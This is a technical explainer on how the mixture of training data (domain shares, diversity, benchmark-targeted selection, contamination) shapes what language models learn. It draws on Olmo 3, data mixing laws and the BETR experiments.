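# Narrow and diverse training data: how the composition of the data shapes what a language model learns

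## Training data composition and how its effects are measured

A language model is a neural network that learns from training data to predict text. The composition of that data is the mix of sources, topics and forms it contains, including the proportion from each source. Two models with the same architecture (the arrangement of the network's layers), size and training settings can still differ in what they do well, because one trained mostly on web pages and the other mostly on exam questions. Developers therefore often have to choose between narrow data, which resembles the particular tasks they care about, and diverse data, which covers many topics, tasks and forms.

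Models process text as tokens, short strings of characters that are often a word or a piece of one. At each position in a text the model assigns a probability to every token in a fixed list, and training adjusts the network's internal numbers (its weights) so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. The usual score is next-token loss. For a text of N tokens, *STAMP Your Content* (2025), a paper on detecting whether a text was in a training set, gives it as

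$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P(s_i \mid s_1, \ldots, s_{i-1})$$

A lower loss is better. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of log 2, about 0.69. Researchers often report perplexity instead, which is the exponential of the loss. This model has a perplexity of 2, the same as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens.

### The stages of training

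Most developers of recent models keep their training data private, but the Allen Institute for AI did not do so for its Olmo 3 family of models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the data for every stage of training and how the team chose it, so the models make a good running example.

Pretraining comes first and takes by far the most computation. The model learns to predict the next token in text, in this case about 5.9 trillion tokens: 76% web pages, 14% academic PDFs, 7% computer code, and small amounts of mathematical web pages, scientific papers and encyclopedias. The team started with 252.6 billion crawled web documents and kept 9.7 billion after filtering and removing duplicates. To set the proportions, they trained many tiny models on different mixtures and measured how well each predicted the correct answers to questions from benchmarks, which are fixed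 sets of questions or tasks for scoring models. They then fitted a regression to predict the score from the mixture and chose the mixture with the best predicted score, subject to a limit on repeating scarce text. Benchmarks therefore influence the data from the first stage of training, even if none of their questions appear in it.

The survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) defines a data mixture as a set of weights, one for each domain, where a domain is usually a data source. Some developers set the weights by a simple rule, such as making them proportional to the size of each source. Comparing mixtures on small models usually finds better ones, but it relies on the assumption that the mixture that works best at small scale also works best at large scale.

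Mid-training is a shorter stage of next-token training on selected data. The term is recent and loosely defined. *OctoThinker* (2025) traces it to an OpenAI job description from mid-2024, and *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines it as any phase between pretraining and what follows. According to *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025), the aim is to improve particular abilities, such as mathematics and coding, without losing general ones. Olmo 3's mid-training used 100 billion tokens, much of it mathematics, code and question-answer pairs written by other models. Developers usually keep some ordinary text in the mix to help preserve general abilities. In the 600-billion-token mid-training schedule described in *ZGCM-1* (2026), the share of replayed pretraining data starts at 13% and falls to 9%.

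The next stage, supervised fine-tuning, trains the model on example prompts paired with the desired answers. The Olmo team collected about 2.3 million examples for their reasoning model, taking most prompts from public collections and most answers from two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. In reinforcement learning, the last stage, the model writes its own answers and a score rewards or penalises them. The data consists of prompts and a way of scoring the answers. Olmo 3 used about 105,000 prompts. A program checked the mathematical answers, test cases checked the code, and another language model graded open-ended chat. For the smaller of its two reasoning models, the team removed any prompt that the model solved in more than five of eight attempts, so the dataset depended partly on the model.

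Other developers follow much the same order. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) lists all of these stages, plus two that Olmo 3 also has: training on longer documents after mid-training, and training on pairs of better and worse answers before reinforcement learning.

### How datasets of equal size can differ

A hypothetical corpus contains one million tokens, of which 600,000 are news, 300,000 are cookery and 100,000 are school chemistry. Each row below shows the corpus with one thing changed and the total still at one million tokens.

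| Change | The new corpus | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Shares of domains | 100,000 tokens of news, 300,000 of cookery, 600,000 of chemistry | The list of domains |
| Range of topics | Every cookery text is about bread | The share of each domain |
| Format | The chemistry consists of multiple-choice questions | The chemical facts |
| Repetition | The chemistry is 10,000 tokens, ten times over | The share of chemistry |
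| Style and vocabulary | "Sodium chloride dissociates in water" becomes "Salt comes apart in water", and so on throughout | The topics and, roughly, the facts |

Real datasets rarely differ in only one of these ways. Turning a textbook into multiple-choice questions changes its vocabulary as well as its format, and repeating a text ten times leaves less room for other facts.

Velasco and Roque (2025), in *Rethinking the Role of Text Complexity in Language Model Pretraining*, tried to isolate the effects of style and vocabulary. They had a language model rewrite two billion tokens of educational web pages in plainer English, then trained small models from scratch on either the original or the plain version. The number of distinct words fell from 5.23 million to 2.76 million, but most paragraphs kept their meaning, according to an automatic measure of similarity. After fine-tuning on seven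 language tasks, the largest models scored nearly the same, with 71.2 for the original text and 70.8 for the plain text. Without fine-tuning, the effect depended on the task. Models trained on the original text did better on easy science questions (41.0 against 34.0), while those trained on the plain text did slightly better on a supplementary grammar test (63.8 against 61.9).

The plain version came to only 1.71 billion tokens, because plainer text tends to be shorter. This complicates the design, since anyone who rewrites a corpus has to decide whether to hold its content or its length fixed.

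A domain's *share* is the fraction of training tokens that come from it. *Coverage* is how much of the range of topics, tasks and forms of text the data includes. *Diversity* is how much the training examples differ from one another. A thousand bread recipes by a thousand cooks can be quite diverse and still cover little besides bread, while an encyclopedia written to a rigid template covers many topics but has little diversity of form.

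Papers don't keep to these meanings. Some use "coverage" for a domain's share. *Benchmark Shadows* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses "coverage-expanding" for data that increases semantic diversity, which combines two of these ideas. Share also depends on the unit being counted. *Rufus-Air* (2026) reports the shares in its fine-tuning set of nine million examples separately by example and by token. In Olmo 3's mid-training mix, quiz questions made from Reddit posts supply 5.9% of the tokens but about 43% of the documents.

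### Relevance, training on the test task and contamination

If a model scores higher on MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems, after its training data changes, the meaning of the increase depends a lot on how the new data relates to the benchmark.

The data might be relevant to the skills a benchmark tests. A web page that explains how to factor a polynomial helps a model answer algebra questions, even if the page wasn't written with the MATH benchmark in mind.

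Or the developers might have used what they knew about the benchmark. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task. Olmo 3 has a clear case. For each of the 7,500 problems in MATH's official training set, the team generated 100 similar problems and then wrote solutions to them. This is task-aligned data: it resembles the test without containing the test questions. Further training on an equal mix of this data and web text raised the MATH score by 13.2 points, and the score on GSM8K, a different benchmark of school word problems, by 13.9. (Both gains are relative to the model before the extra training, so some of the improvement may come from the extra training as such.)

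Contamination is the presence of test questions in the training data. Ettinger and colleagues found entire validation or test sets inside older public datasets, and ran mid-training twice, with and without the contaminated documents. Cleaning lowered scores substantially on some benchmarks, including the reading tests DROP and SQuAD, but it also removed legitimate training examples, so memorised answers may not explain the whole decline. Contamination doesn't always inflate scores. On GSM8K, the model trained on cleaned data scored higher, even though the uncleaned data contained the entire benchmark. The developers of Marin, another open model, had seen the same effect and attributed it to the leaked copies being formatted differently from the test.

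The boundary between relevant training data and training on the test task is blurry, and the text alone isn't enough to draw it. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues count selecting pretraining data by its effect on benchmark scores as implicit training on the test task, though they consider it acceptable, or at least unavoidable, rather than cheating. Olmo 3's pretraining mixture meets their definition, although three quarters of it is web pages. The same page about polynomials can be ordinary relevant text in one dataset and part of a benchmark-driven selection in another. Contamination is easier to define but not always easy to find. The Olmo team searched its fine-tuning data for runs of eight tokens shared with a test question, a method that would miss a thorough paraphrase.

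### Why training loss cannot rank datasets

Final training loss is not a reliable way to compare datasets, because each model's loss is measured on its own training data, and some text is easier to predict. A model trained on one sentence repeated a million times would reach a loss close to zero but learn almost nothing.

The rewritten web pages give a more realistic example. A predictor that uses only word frequencies would have an uncertainty of 10.58 bits per word on the original pages, equivalent to a choice among about 1,500 equally likely words. On the plain version, its uncertainty would be 9.87 bits, or about 940 words. The plain text therefore gets a lower loss even when the predictor has learned nothing about language beyond how often each word occurs.

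The obvious fix is to measure every model's loss on the same validation text, but *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) shows that the choice of text can reverse which pretraining dataset looks better for a given task. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that when its developers ranked models by loss on held-out training documents, the ranking agreed with benchmark results only 42% of the time. With other validation texts, agreement rose to between 87% and 94%. These higher figures are less impressive than they seem, because one of the texts consisted of benchmark data and the developers had chosen another for its agreement with programming benchmarks.

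In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), models of different sizes, trained with different ways of stretching a dataset, all fell on one curve relating validation loss to task performance. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) likely reconciles this result with the contrary evidence. It found that the choice of pretraining data affected how one loss carries over to another, while almost none of the other factors tested did. If so, a common validation loss is a decent guide when models share a data source but an unreliable one when the sources differ, which is the case that matters for questions about composition.

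### Testing the effect of composition

Another way to measure the effects of data composition is to score models on tasks in a controlled experiment. Researchers keep the architecture, optimiser (the procedure that updates the weights) and token budget fixed, change only the data, and compare the scores. Zou and colleagues also did one run in which they kept the data the same and changed only the learning rate (the size of each update), to check whether training settings could produce the same pattern.

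Chance complicates the interpretation of such experiments. The Olmo team ran mid-training of its larger model twice on the same data with different random seeds, and the average mathematics scores were 66.8 and 65.4, so a one-point gap between two datasets would mean little there. A fixed training budget is another complication, because adding one kind of text means removing another. When the team tested a candidate dataset, it typically trained on five billion tokens of it plus five billion of web text, and compared that with training on ten billion of web text alone. This comparison measures only whether the candidate is better than more web text.

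The choice of tasks matters as much as the controls. The team also tried two deliberately lopsided mid-training mixes of 100 billion tokens each:

| Mid-training mix | Mathematics | Code | Multiple choice outside science | Written-answer questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web, questions and instructions; no mathematics or code | 27.5 | 11.9 | 78.1 | 72.5 |
| Mathematics, code and reasoning, with web text; no questions or instructions | 60.8 | 35.6 | 69.6 | 65.9 |
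| Balanced final mix | 57.3 | 31.2 | 77.4 | 73.1 |

Someone who looked only at mathematics and code would pick the second mix and miss that it scored about seven points lower elsewhere. A good experiment therefore measures performance on both the tasks that the data targets and held-out tasks, which played no part in choosing the data. Held-out tasks can still be familiar, though. The Olmo team held out four benchmarks, but each matches a broad ability that the team was targeting, so they mostly test whether the data was fitted too closely to particular benchmarks. A task is out of distribution only if it differs from the training data in a way that matters for the result.

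Controlled pretraining gives the most direct evidence about cause, but every condition requires a full training run, so the models are usually small and the conditions few. Fine-tuning takes little enough compute to repeat over many datasets, but because the model has already been pretrained, it measures how new data changes existing abilities. Experiments on behaviour can use the same controls while scoring how a model acts instead of whether it answers correctly, though they detect only the behaviour that their prompts elicit. Mathematical theory can explain why a mixture should matter if real networks satisfy its assumptions, which is often hard to check.

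Comparisons of released models are more realistic than small experiments but less controlled, because the models differ in data, size, settings and training length all at once. Zou and colleagues call their own such comparison correlational. Retraining every model on the same data would show whether data causes the differences between them, but Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues judge that infeasible and far too expensive.

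## Theoretical reasons why the mixture changes what is learned

In pretraining, each piece of text comes from domain *i* with probability h_i, which is the domain's share. The average loss that training tries to lower is therefore

$$L_h(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} h_i\, L_i(\theta)$$

where θ stands for the model's weights and L_i is the average next-token loss on domain *i*. The gradient, which sets the direction of each update to the weights, is a sum of the same form: each domain contributes its own gradient multiplied by its share. If two domains' gradients point in similar directions, an update that helps one also helps the other. If they point in opposite directions, the update is a compromise, and the domain with the larger share gets more of what it needs.

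Developers usually care about a different weighted sum, with weights w_i for how much each domain matters to them. The survey of data mixing by Chen and colleagues describes the choice of mixture as a problem with two levels. The inner level trains a model on shares h, which gives weights θ(h). The outer level looks for the shares whose trained model has the lowest loss on the target:

$$h^* = \arg\min_h \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\, L_i(\theta(h))$$

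For a model with unlimited capacity and data, the mixture would matter only where the context could come from more than one domain. *Optimizing Pre-Training Data Mixtures with Mixtures of Data Expert Models* (2025) proves that the best predictor in an expressive enough class is close to an average of the domains' own next-token distributions, weighted by each domain's share of the data. If a context is more common in some domains than in others, the weights must also reflect that. After the word "Java", the ideal prediction depends on how much of the corpus is about programming and how much is about coffee. After thirty lines of Java code, only programming is plausible, so the shares no longer affect the prediction. Real models have limited capacity and data, so most of the theory is about the effects of those limits.

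### Formulas that predict loss from the shares

Ye, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Laws*, which first appeared in 2024, trained small models on five mixtures of GitHub code and web pages. Once they subtracted a constant, the logarithm of each domain's loss fell in a straight line as its share rose. For three domains they tried four formulas on 24 mixtures, checked them on eight more, and kept one that was both accurate and short:

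$$L_i(h) = c_i + k_i \exp\Big(\sum_{j} t_{ij} h_j\Big)$$

A negative t_ij means that text from domain *j* lowers the loss on domain *i*. When they fitted the formula to five broad domains, most pairs had little effect on each other, but training on dialogue lowered the loss on internet text, and training on symbolic data (such as code) raised it on prose. They had ruled out a power law in a domain's share of the training data because it would make the loss infinite at a share of zero, whereas a model that never trained on a domain still has a finite loss there.

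Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, added the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D. Their additive law for the loss on a target domain is

$$L = E + \frac{1}{\sum_i C_i h_i^{\gamma_i}} + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

In the additive law, the shares appear in only one term, so the best mixture is the same at every scale. In the joint law, A and B also depend on the shares, so the best mixture changes with scale. The joint law includes the additive law as a special case, so it should always fit the original runs at least as well, but it didn't always predict better on models larger than those used for fitting (up to 7 billion parameters). For GitHub code, the average error was 2.5% for the joint law and 1.2% for the additive law. For scientific papers, it was 1.6% for the joint law and 2.1% for the additive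 law.

All three laws are fitted to data rather than derived from theory, and the choice of formula determines some of the predictions in advance. If only performance on one domain matters, the exponential law predicts that the best mixture is a single training domain, because its exponent is linear in the shares. Under the additive law, if the exponents γ lie between 0 and 1, the first small amount of any helpful domain has a very large effect, so the predicted best mixture includes some of every helpful domain. A good fit to either law is therefore weak evidence about whether a single target benefits from variety, unless the experiments include mixtures near the extremes.

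Mixing laws can also extrapolate poorly. Yuan, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting*, found that the relative importance of domains in small runs reversed with ten times as much data, and that power laws fitted to the small runs failed to predict the later losses. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Aioli*, showed that several methods for choosing a mixture each implicitly assume a mixing law, and often set its parameters inaccurately. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) states that earlier laws extrapolate poorly to large models, and proposes one in which model size and mixture interact nonlinearly.

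### A worked example

Suppose there are two equally difficult domains, and the loss in each is its share to the power −0.3. Domain 1 accounts for 90% of what the developer cares about. If h is the share of domain 1, the quantity to minimise is

$$0.9\,h^{-0.3} + 0.1\,(1-h)^{-0.3}$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives h/(1−h) = 9^(1/1.3) ≈ 5.42, so the best share is about 84%.

| Share of domain 1 | Loss in domain 1 | Loss in domain 2 | Weighted loss |
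|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.231 | 1.231 | 1.231 |
| 70% | 1.113 | 1.435 | 1.145 |
| 84.4% | 1.052 | 1.747 | 1.122 |
| 90% | 1.032 | 1.995 | 1.128 |
| 99% | 1.003 | 3.981 | 1.301 |

The best share is below 90% because returns diminish. Domain 1 already has so much data that the last few percent help more in domain 2. The curve is flat near the optimum, so any share from 70% to 90% gives a weighted loss within about 2% of the best, while a share of 99% gives one 16% worse.

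Suppose there is also transfer between the domains, so that a token from either one is worth a tenth of a token in the other. Domain 1 then has an effective share of h + 0.1(1−h), and domain 2 has (1−h) + 0.1h. The best share for domain 1 rises to 92%, because domain 2 now benefits from domain 1's data and needs less of its own. If a token is worth more than about 0.18 of a token in the other domain, the best choice is to train on domain 1 alone.

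One-way transfer can have the opposite effect. If domain 2 helps domain 1 at a rate of 0.5 but gets no help in return, the best share of domain 1 falls to 73%. Transfer between domains therefore does not by itself justify a broader mixture, because the best mixture depends on which domain helps which, and by how much.

### Capacity, noise and help from other domains

Dai and Zheng (2026) offer an explanation for such regularities in *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*. They treat each domain as a list of skills, from common to rare, whose frequencies follow a power law. The domains share the common skills, such as basic grammar, but each has its own rare ones. A model can learn only a limited number of skills, so it learns those whose absence would most increase its loss on the training mixture. Raising one domain's share makes its rare skills matter more to that loss, and they displace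 rare skills from every other domain. A domain's loss can therefore depend on the other domains' shares as well as its own.

With capacity competition alone, the best training shares equal the target weights, so the best share for domain 1 in the example above is 90% rather than 84%. This is because training already allows for diminishing returns when it divides capacity between the domains. If the capacity-limited loss also has an exponent of 0.3, a model trained on a 90:10 mixture devotes about 84% of its specialised capacity to domain 1. Training on an 84:16 mixture would make the correction twice and leave domain 1 with about 79%.

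Dai and Zheng regard this as a flaw, since the best mixtures in practice often differ from the target. Their full model therefore adds a term for noise, because a model learns a skill less accurately if it has seen few examples:

$$L_i \approx c_i\, x_i^{-b_i} + A_i (D h_i)^{-a_i} + E_i$$

Here x_i is how far down domain *i*'s list of skills the model gets, and D·h_i is the number of tokens from that domain. The noise term alone gives the best share as 84%. With both terms, the best share in the example is between 84% and 90%, closer to 84% if data is the main constraint and closer to 90% if model size is. In general, noise moves the optimum toward domains that are harder to learn.

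They derived this formula for linear regression trained in one pass over the data, assuming that the domains' rare features don't overlap. For language models, they fitted its constants. Across 64 one-billion-parameter models trained on different mixtures of 17 domains, the formula's average error on mixtures left out of the fit was 1.5%, compared with 2.2% for an additive law with seven times as many free parameters. This is good evidence that the formula has a useful form, but weaker evidence for the mechanism, because nobody counted the skills in the models.

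The account also explains little about how domains help each other beyond the shared basics. *When do data mixtures improve scaling laws?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies that question, again in linear regression. In its setting, each domain adds information about a feature in proportion to the number of samples times the feature's variance in that domain, divided by the noise. If a feature has a variance of 0.001 in the target domain and 0.1 in another, and the noise is equal, one sample from the other domain is as informative about that feature as 100 from the target.

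An auxiliary domain is most useful when it has many examples of features that are rare but important in the target domain. Wu and colleagues prove that, in that case, a mixture can reduce the target error at a faster rate than either dataset alone, provided that the two datasets grow in suitable proportions. Their language-model experiments showed a similar pattern. The proof assumes that the same input has the same answer in every domain, so it does not cover the kind of conflict that Ye and colleagues saw between symbolic data and prose.

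### Sudden jumps in learning facts

A model's learning of particular facts may not change smoothly with the mixture, even though mixing laws are smooth. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into educational web text. Each biography gave a person's birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. They tested whether the model could complete a sentence such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is".

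A model with 70 million parameters learned almost none of 320,000 biographies when they made up 25% or less of its training data, and began to improve steadily only when their share exceeded 30%. A model with 410 million parameters, trained on four times as many biographies, learned almost nothing at a share of 30% but reached 80% accuracy at 40%. Longer training barely helped. At a share of 20%, the smaller model saw each biography about 3,000 times and still scored close to zero.

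Their explanation is again competition for capacity. Let r be the biographies' share and p the frequency of each fact within them. Storing one more bit about the facts lowers the overall loss by r·p. Storing one more bit about the web text lowers it by (1−r) times the marginal value of web knowledge, which shrinks as the model grows. A model that uses its capacity optimally stores none of the facts until the first reduction exceeds the second. Because all the biographies are equally frequent, the model starts storing facts from all of them at the same threshold.

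If loss on web data falls with model size M as M^(−α), the minimum frequency at which a fact must appear to be learned is proportional to M^(−(α+1)). Gu and colleagues measured α at 0.283, which predicts an exponent of 1.283, and observed 1.152. At the observed value, a model twice as large can learn facts that are about 2.2 times rarer. They derived the threshold for an ideal learner and fitted α to data, so comparing the two exponents is a real but approximate test of the theory.

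One implication is that narrower data can help. If the biographies' share of the training data stays fixed, discarding some of them means the model sees each remaining one more often. For the model with 410 million parameters, accuracy was near zero with all the biographies, 24% with a quarter of them, and 40% with 56% of them, but near zero again with 62.5%.

Real sources contain facts of many frequencies, which cross the threshold at different points. The average can then look smooth, so these jumps are compatible with the mixing laws. But a source can look useless in tests on a small model only because its facts are below the threshold at that size, which makes small models less reliable for choosing data for large ones.

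### The task-diversity threshold

Gu and colleagues' theory assumes that a model comes close to the lowest loss its capacity allows. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) found a case where a model generalizes because it misses the lowest loss. They trained small transformers (the type of network behind most language models) on sequences of pairs, each with an input x and an output y. Within a sequence, every output followed the same hidden rule, y = w·x plus noise, where w and x are lists of eight numbers. The network had to work out the rule from up to 16 examples in its input, with its weights fixed. Each distinct w counts as one task.

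Two ideal strategies serve as reference points. The first is to store every w from training and find which of them best match the examples, which gives the lowest possible training loss. The second is ridge regression, a standard method of fitting a line that works for any w, including new ones.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the network behaved like the memorising strategy and did badly on new tasks. As the number of tasks grew, it moved toward ridge regression. The effect of training on more sequences per task reversed somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. With fewer tasks than that, more sequences moved the network closer to the memorising strategy and made it worse on new tasks. With more tasks, extra sequences moved it closer to ridge regression, even though the set of tasks was still finite and memorising them would have given a lower training loss.

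So the effect of more data depended on how diverse the data already was. This result also means that the training objective doesn't fully determine what a network learns. Raventós and colleagues suspect the cause is an implicit bias in training toward simpler solutions. Consistent with this, an explicit penalty on large weights lowered the threshold, though it also worsened performance.

The threshold rose moderately with the difficulty of the problem, roughly doubling each time the length of w doubled. It was lower for a smaller network, between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. These numbers cannot be applied to language, because there is no agreed way to divide a corpus into tasks and count them. The regression tasks are also unusually similar to one another, since every w, in training and in testing, comes from the same bell-shaped distribution.

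### What later training can draw out

Average loss also hides something that matters for reinforcement learning, which can only reward answers that the model actually produces. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, study a simpler procedure called Best-of-N, which samples N answers and keeps the one with the highest score. They define a model's coverage profile as

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N = P\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\hat{\pi}(y \mid x)} \geq N\right]$$

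where π is the data's distribution of answers y to a prompt x, and π̂ is the model's. It is the probability that an answer drawn from the data is at least N times less likely under the model. Lower is better. (This is a property of a model, unlike the coverage of a dataset.)

Two hypothetical models show the difference. Each prompt has one right answer. Model A gives it a probability of 1/8 on every prompt. Model B gives it a probability of 1 on 90% of prompts and about one in a billion on the rest. Their average losses are the same. With one attempt per prompt, A solves 12.5% of prompts and B solves 90%. With 50 attempts, A solves 99.9% and B still solves 90%. Cov_50 is 0 for A and 0.1 for B.

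Chen and colleagues prove that Best-of-N works when a model's coverage profile is good and fails when it is not, and that next-token training tends to improve the profile faster than it improves the average loss. In their experiments on a graph-reasoning task, the coverage profile sometimes got worse while the loss relative to the data kept improving, and for large N the profile predicted success better than the loss did. They say some form of coverage is probably necessary for reinforcement learning, but they don't prove it.

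The important assumption for data composition is that the pretraining data itself contains good answers to the task with reasonable probability. Leaving out a rare type of problem may hardly change the average loss, but it can leave later training with almost no good answers to reward.

### Why distance between distributions settles little

A classical way to reason about training on one distribution and testing on another is to bound the difference in error. If a model's error on any example is between 0 and 1, then

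$$\text{error on target} \leq \text{error on training mixture} + \mathrm{TV}(P_h, P_T)$$

The last term is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the training distribution P_h and the target distribution P_T assign to the same event. It ranges from 0 to 1.

The bound is correct but usually too loose to be useful. Recipes and chemistry papers almost never contain the same passages, so their distance is close to 1, and the bound allows any error on the target. The problem is worse for long texts. If a feature appears at 50% of positions in one source and 60% in another, the distance is 0.1 for a single position but more than 0.99 for 1,000 independent positions. Chen and colleagues face a related problem. Their simplest guarantee for Best-of-N uses a measure of divergence that grows with the length of the answer, so the number of samples required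 grows exponentially.

The distance term also doesn't help with choosing shares. In the worked example it is zero at 90%, which ignores the effect of limited data. If only domain 1 matters, it is zero at 100%, so minimising it always selects the narrowest data, however much another domain would help. Domain-adaptation theory has a finer version, which counts only the differences that a given class of models can detect and adds the error of the best single model for both distributions. Both quantities are hard to estimate for a large network. The regression analysis by Wu and colleagues does better because it tracks which features differ, but it requires much stronger assumptions.

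### Predictions that experiments can test

Moderate shares should beat extreme ones when the target includes several domains. The worked example suggests that performance varies little among moderate mixtures but drops steeply near the extremes. A test therefore needs some lopsided mixtures, since small differences between moderate ones may be no larger than chance. Moderate shares may not be better if strong transfer makes one domain sufficient, or if a source's facts are below Gu and colleagues' threshold, because that source then uses up tokens without teaching those facts.

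Larger models should lose less on a narrow target when the training data becomes broader, since they have room for rarer facts and skills. If so, the gap between a narrow and a broad mixture on the target's own test should shrink as models grow, and how strictly it is best to filter should also change with model size. In the regression experiments, however, the larger network needed more tasks before it generalised, so larger models may also need broader data.

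A model trained on narrow data should outperform a broadly trained one only on tasks similar to that data. Below the diversity threshold, Raventós and colleagues' networks were close to optimal on the tasks they had trained on and poor on new ones, and more training data widened the gap. The equivalent test for language models is to score a narrowly and a broadly trained model on tasks less and less like the narrow data, and see whether the narrow model's lead shrinks and then reverses. The theory doesn't predict where the reversal would happen, because it has no measure of how similar real language tasks are to each other.

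## Pretraining on documents chosen to resemble benchmarks

The theory predicts that narrow training data helps on similar tasks and hurts on others. A direct test on real text is to pretrain a model on the web pages that most resemble a benchmark, then score it on that benchmark and on others. Mizrahi, Larsen and colleagues (2025) did this at Apple with more than 500 models in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*. They argue that data selection always has a target, even if nobody names it, because developers adjust their filters after seeing how the trained models score on benchmarks. Their method, benchmark-targeted ranking (BETR), makes the target explicit.

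### How BETR selects documents

BETR joins each training question from the target benchmarks with its answer to make a short document. It also takes a random sample of 10 million web documents, less than 0.1% of the pool. An embedding model turns each of these texts into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar content get similar lists.

The method then ranks the 10 million documents by their similarity to each benchmark question. A document's score is its best rank across all questions. With over 14,000 questions, a document had to be among the 200 or so closest to at least one of them to score in the top tenth.

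Scoring by best rank favours documents that are very close to one question over those that are fairly close to many. Suppose a page about levers is the 3rd closest to a physics question but the 9 millionth closest to a puzzle about pronouns, while a news page is 1,000th for both. The page about levers scores higher by best rank, even though the news page has a better average rank. Models with 7 billion parameters averaged 62.2 on the target benchmarks when documents were scored by best rank, and 58.2 when they were scored by average relevance.

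Comparing billions of documents with every question would take too long, so the last step was to train a fast classifier on the sample. The classifier uses words and pairs of words to tell the top 10% of documents from the rest. The team ran it on the whole pool and kept the highest-scoring documents, up to 10% of the tokens.

A simpler approach is to train the classifier to tell benchmark questions from web pages. This classifier was right 99.5% of the time, compared with 76% for BETR's, but the model trained on the data it selected scored only 59.7, compared with 62.3 for BETR's. Questions look so different from web pages that a classifier can separate them without learning which pages are useful. Even BETR's top documents had a similarity of only about 0.5 to the nearest question, where 1 would be a perfect match. BETR's data is therefore only loosely aligned with the benchmark tasks,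 since it consists of ordinary web documents rather than imitation test questions.

### Experiments and compute multipliers

The team targeted ten standard benchmarks, including MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects), HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a short description), ARC-Easy (school science), TriviaQA (quiz questions), PIQA (everyday physical know-how) and WinoGrande (working out what an ambiguous sentence refers to). Another version of BETR instead targeted 39 other benchmarks, ranging from arithmetic to law-school admission questions.

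The researchers selected documents from two pools of web text: DCLM-RefinedWeb, with 24 trillion tokens, and Nemotron-CC, with 6.3 trillion, including 1.9 trillion tokens of text rephrased by a model. They mainly compared BETR with DCLM-Baseline, a filter whose classifier was trained on Reddit explanations and instruction-following examples. On Nemotron-CC, they also compared it with that pool's high-quality subset, Nemotron-CC HQ.

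They trained 53 models on each dataset, ranging from 50 million to 6.6 billion parameters. They fitted curves that predict benchmark scores from model size and number of training tokens, and used these to calculate compute multipliers. If dataset A has a compute multiplier of 2 over dataset B, a model trained on A needs half as much compute as one trained on B to reach the same score, assuming each model is the best size for its compute budget.

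When BETR targeted the ten benchmarks, its multiplier over DCLM-Baseline was 1.8 on DCLM-RefinedWeb and 2.5 on Nemotron-CC, where it was also 2.8 over Nemotron-CC HQ. Over no filtering it was 4.7 on both pools. A score that takes 10^22 operations with unfiltered text would therefore take about 2 × 10^21. The multipliers over no filtering on DCLM-RefinedWeb varied greatly between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | DCLM-Baseline | BETR, ten targets | BETR, 39 other targets |
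|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 10.2 | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| PIQA | 1.0 | 9.7 | 0.5 |
| MMLU | 5.7 | 5.7 | 7.9 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 3.1 | 0.7 |
| WinoGrande | 1.7 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| WebQuestions | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Average score on all ten | 2.6 | 4.7 | 3.1 |

Mizrahi and colleagues suggest that selection helps most when the relevant information is concentrated in particular documents, as with school science, and least when it is spread through ordinary text, as with WinoGrande. This can't be the whole explanation, because WebQuestions also tests factual knowledge but gained very little on this pool.

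Large multipliers can correspond to small differences in score, because scores rise slowly with computation. In a longer run with a 7-billion-parameter model and 1.4 trillion tokens of DCLM-RefinedWeb, choosing documents to resemble the ten benchmarks gave an average score of 66.5, compared with 64.8 for DCLM-Baseline and 63.3 for no filtering. Ten repeats of a shorter run had a standard deviation of 0.24 points, so these gaps are probably not due to chance.

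### Aiming at one benchmark

The team also targeted each of the ten benchmarks separately. Each row below describes one 7-billion-parameter model trained on 140 billion tokens from DCLM-RefinedWeb.

| Target | ARC-Easy | HellaSwag | MMLU | TriviaQA | WinoGrande | Average of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 81.1 | 58.4 | 48.1 | 25.7 | 66.4 | 58.1 |
| HellaSwag | 74.1 | 61.5 | 28.7 | 15.6 | 69.0 | 54.1 |
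| MMLU | 78.6 | 50.8 | 53.0 | 25.3 | 69.7 | 56.9 |
| TriviaQA | 76.6 | 50.4 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 65.7 | 58.7 |
| WinoGrande | 69.2 | 59.8 | 27.7 | 21.7 | 72.2 | 54.6 |
| All ten | 79.7 | 59.9 | 48.9 | 40.4 | 71.0 | 62.3 |
| No filter | 72.3 | 56.1 | 27.4 | 33.7 | 68.4 | 56.0 |

On each benchmark, the model pretrained on documents chosen to resemble it scored highest or tied for highest. Targeting one benchmark often improved scores on related ones too. For example, targeting ARC-Easy raised MMLU scores by more than 20 points over no filtering, and targeting TriviaQA raised MMLU scores by 15.

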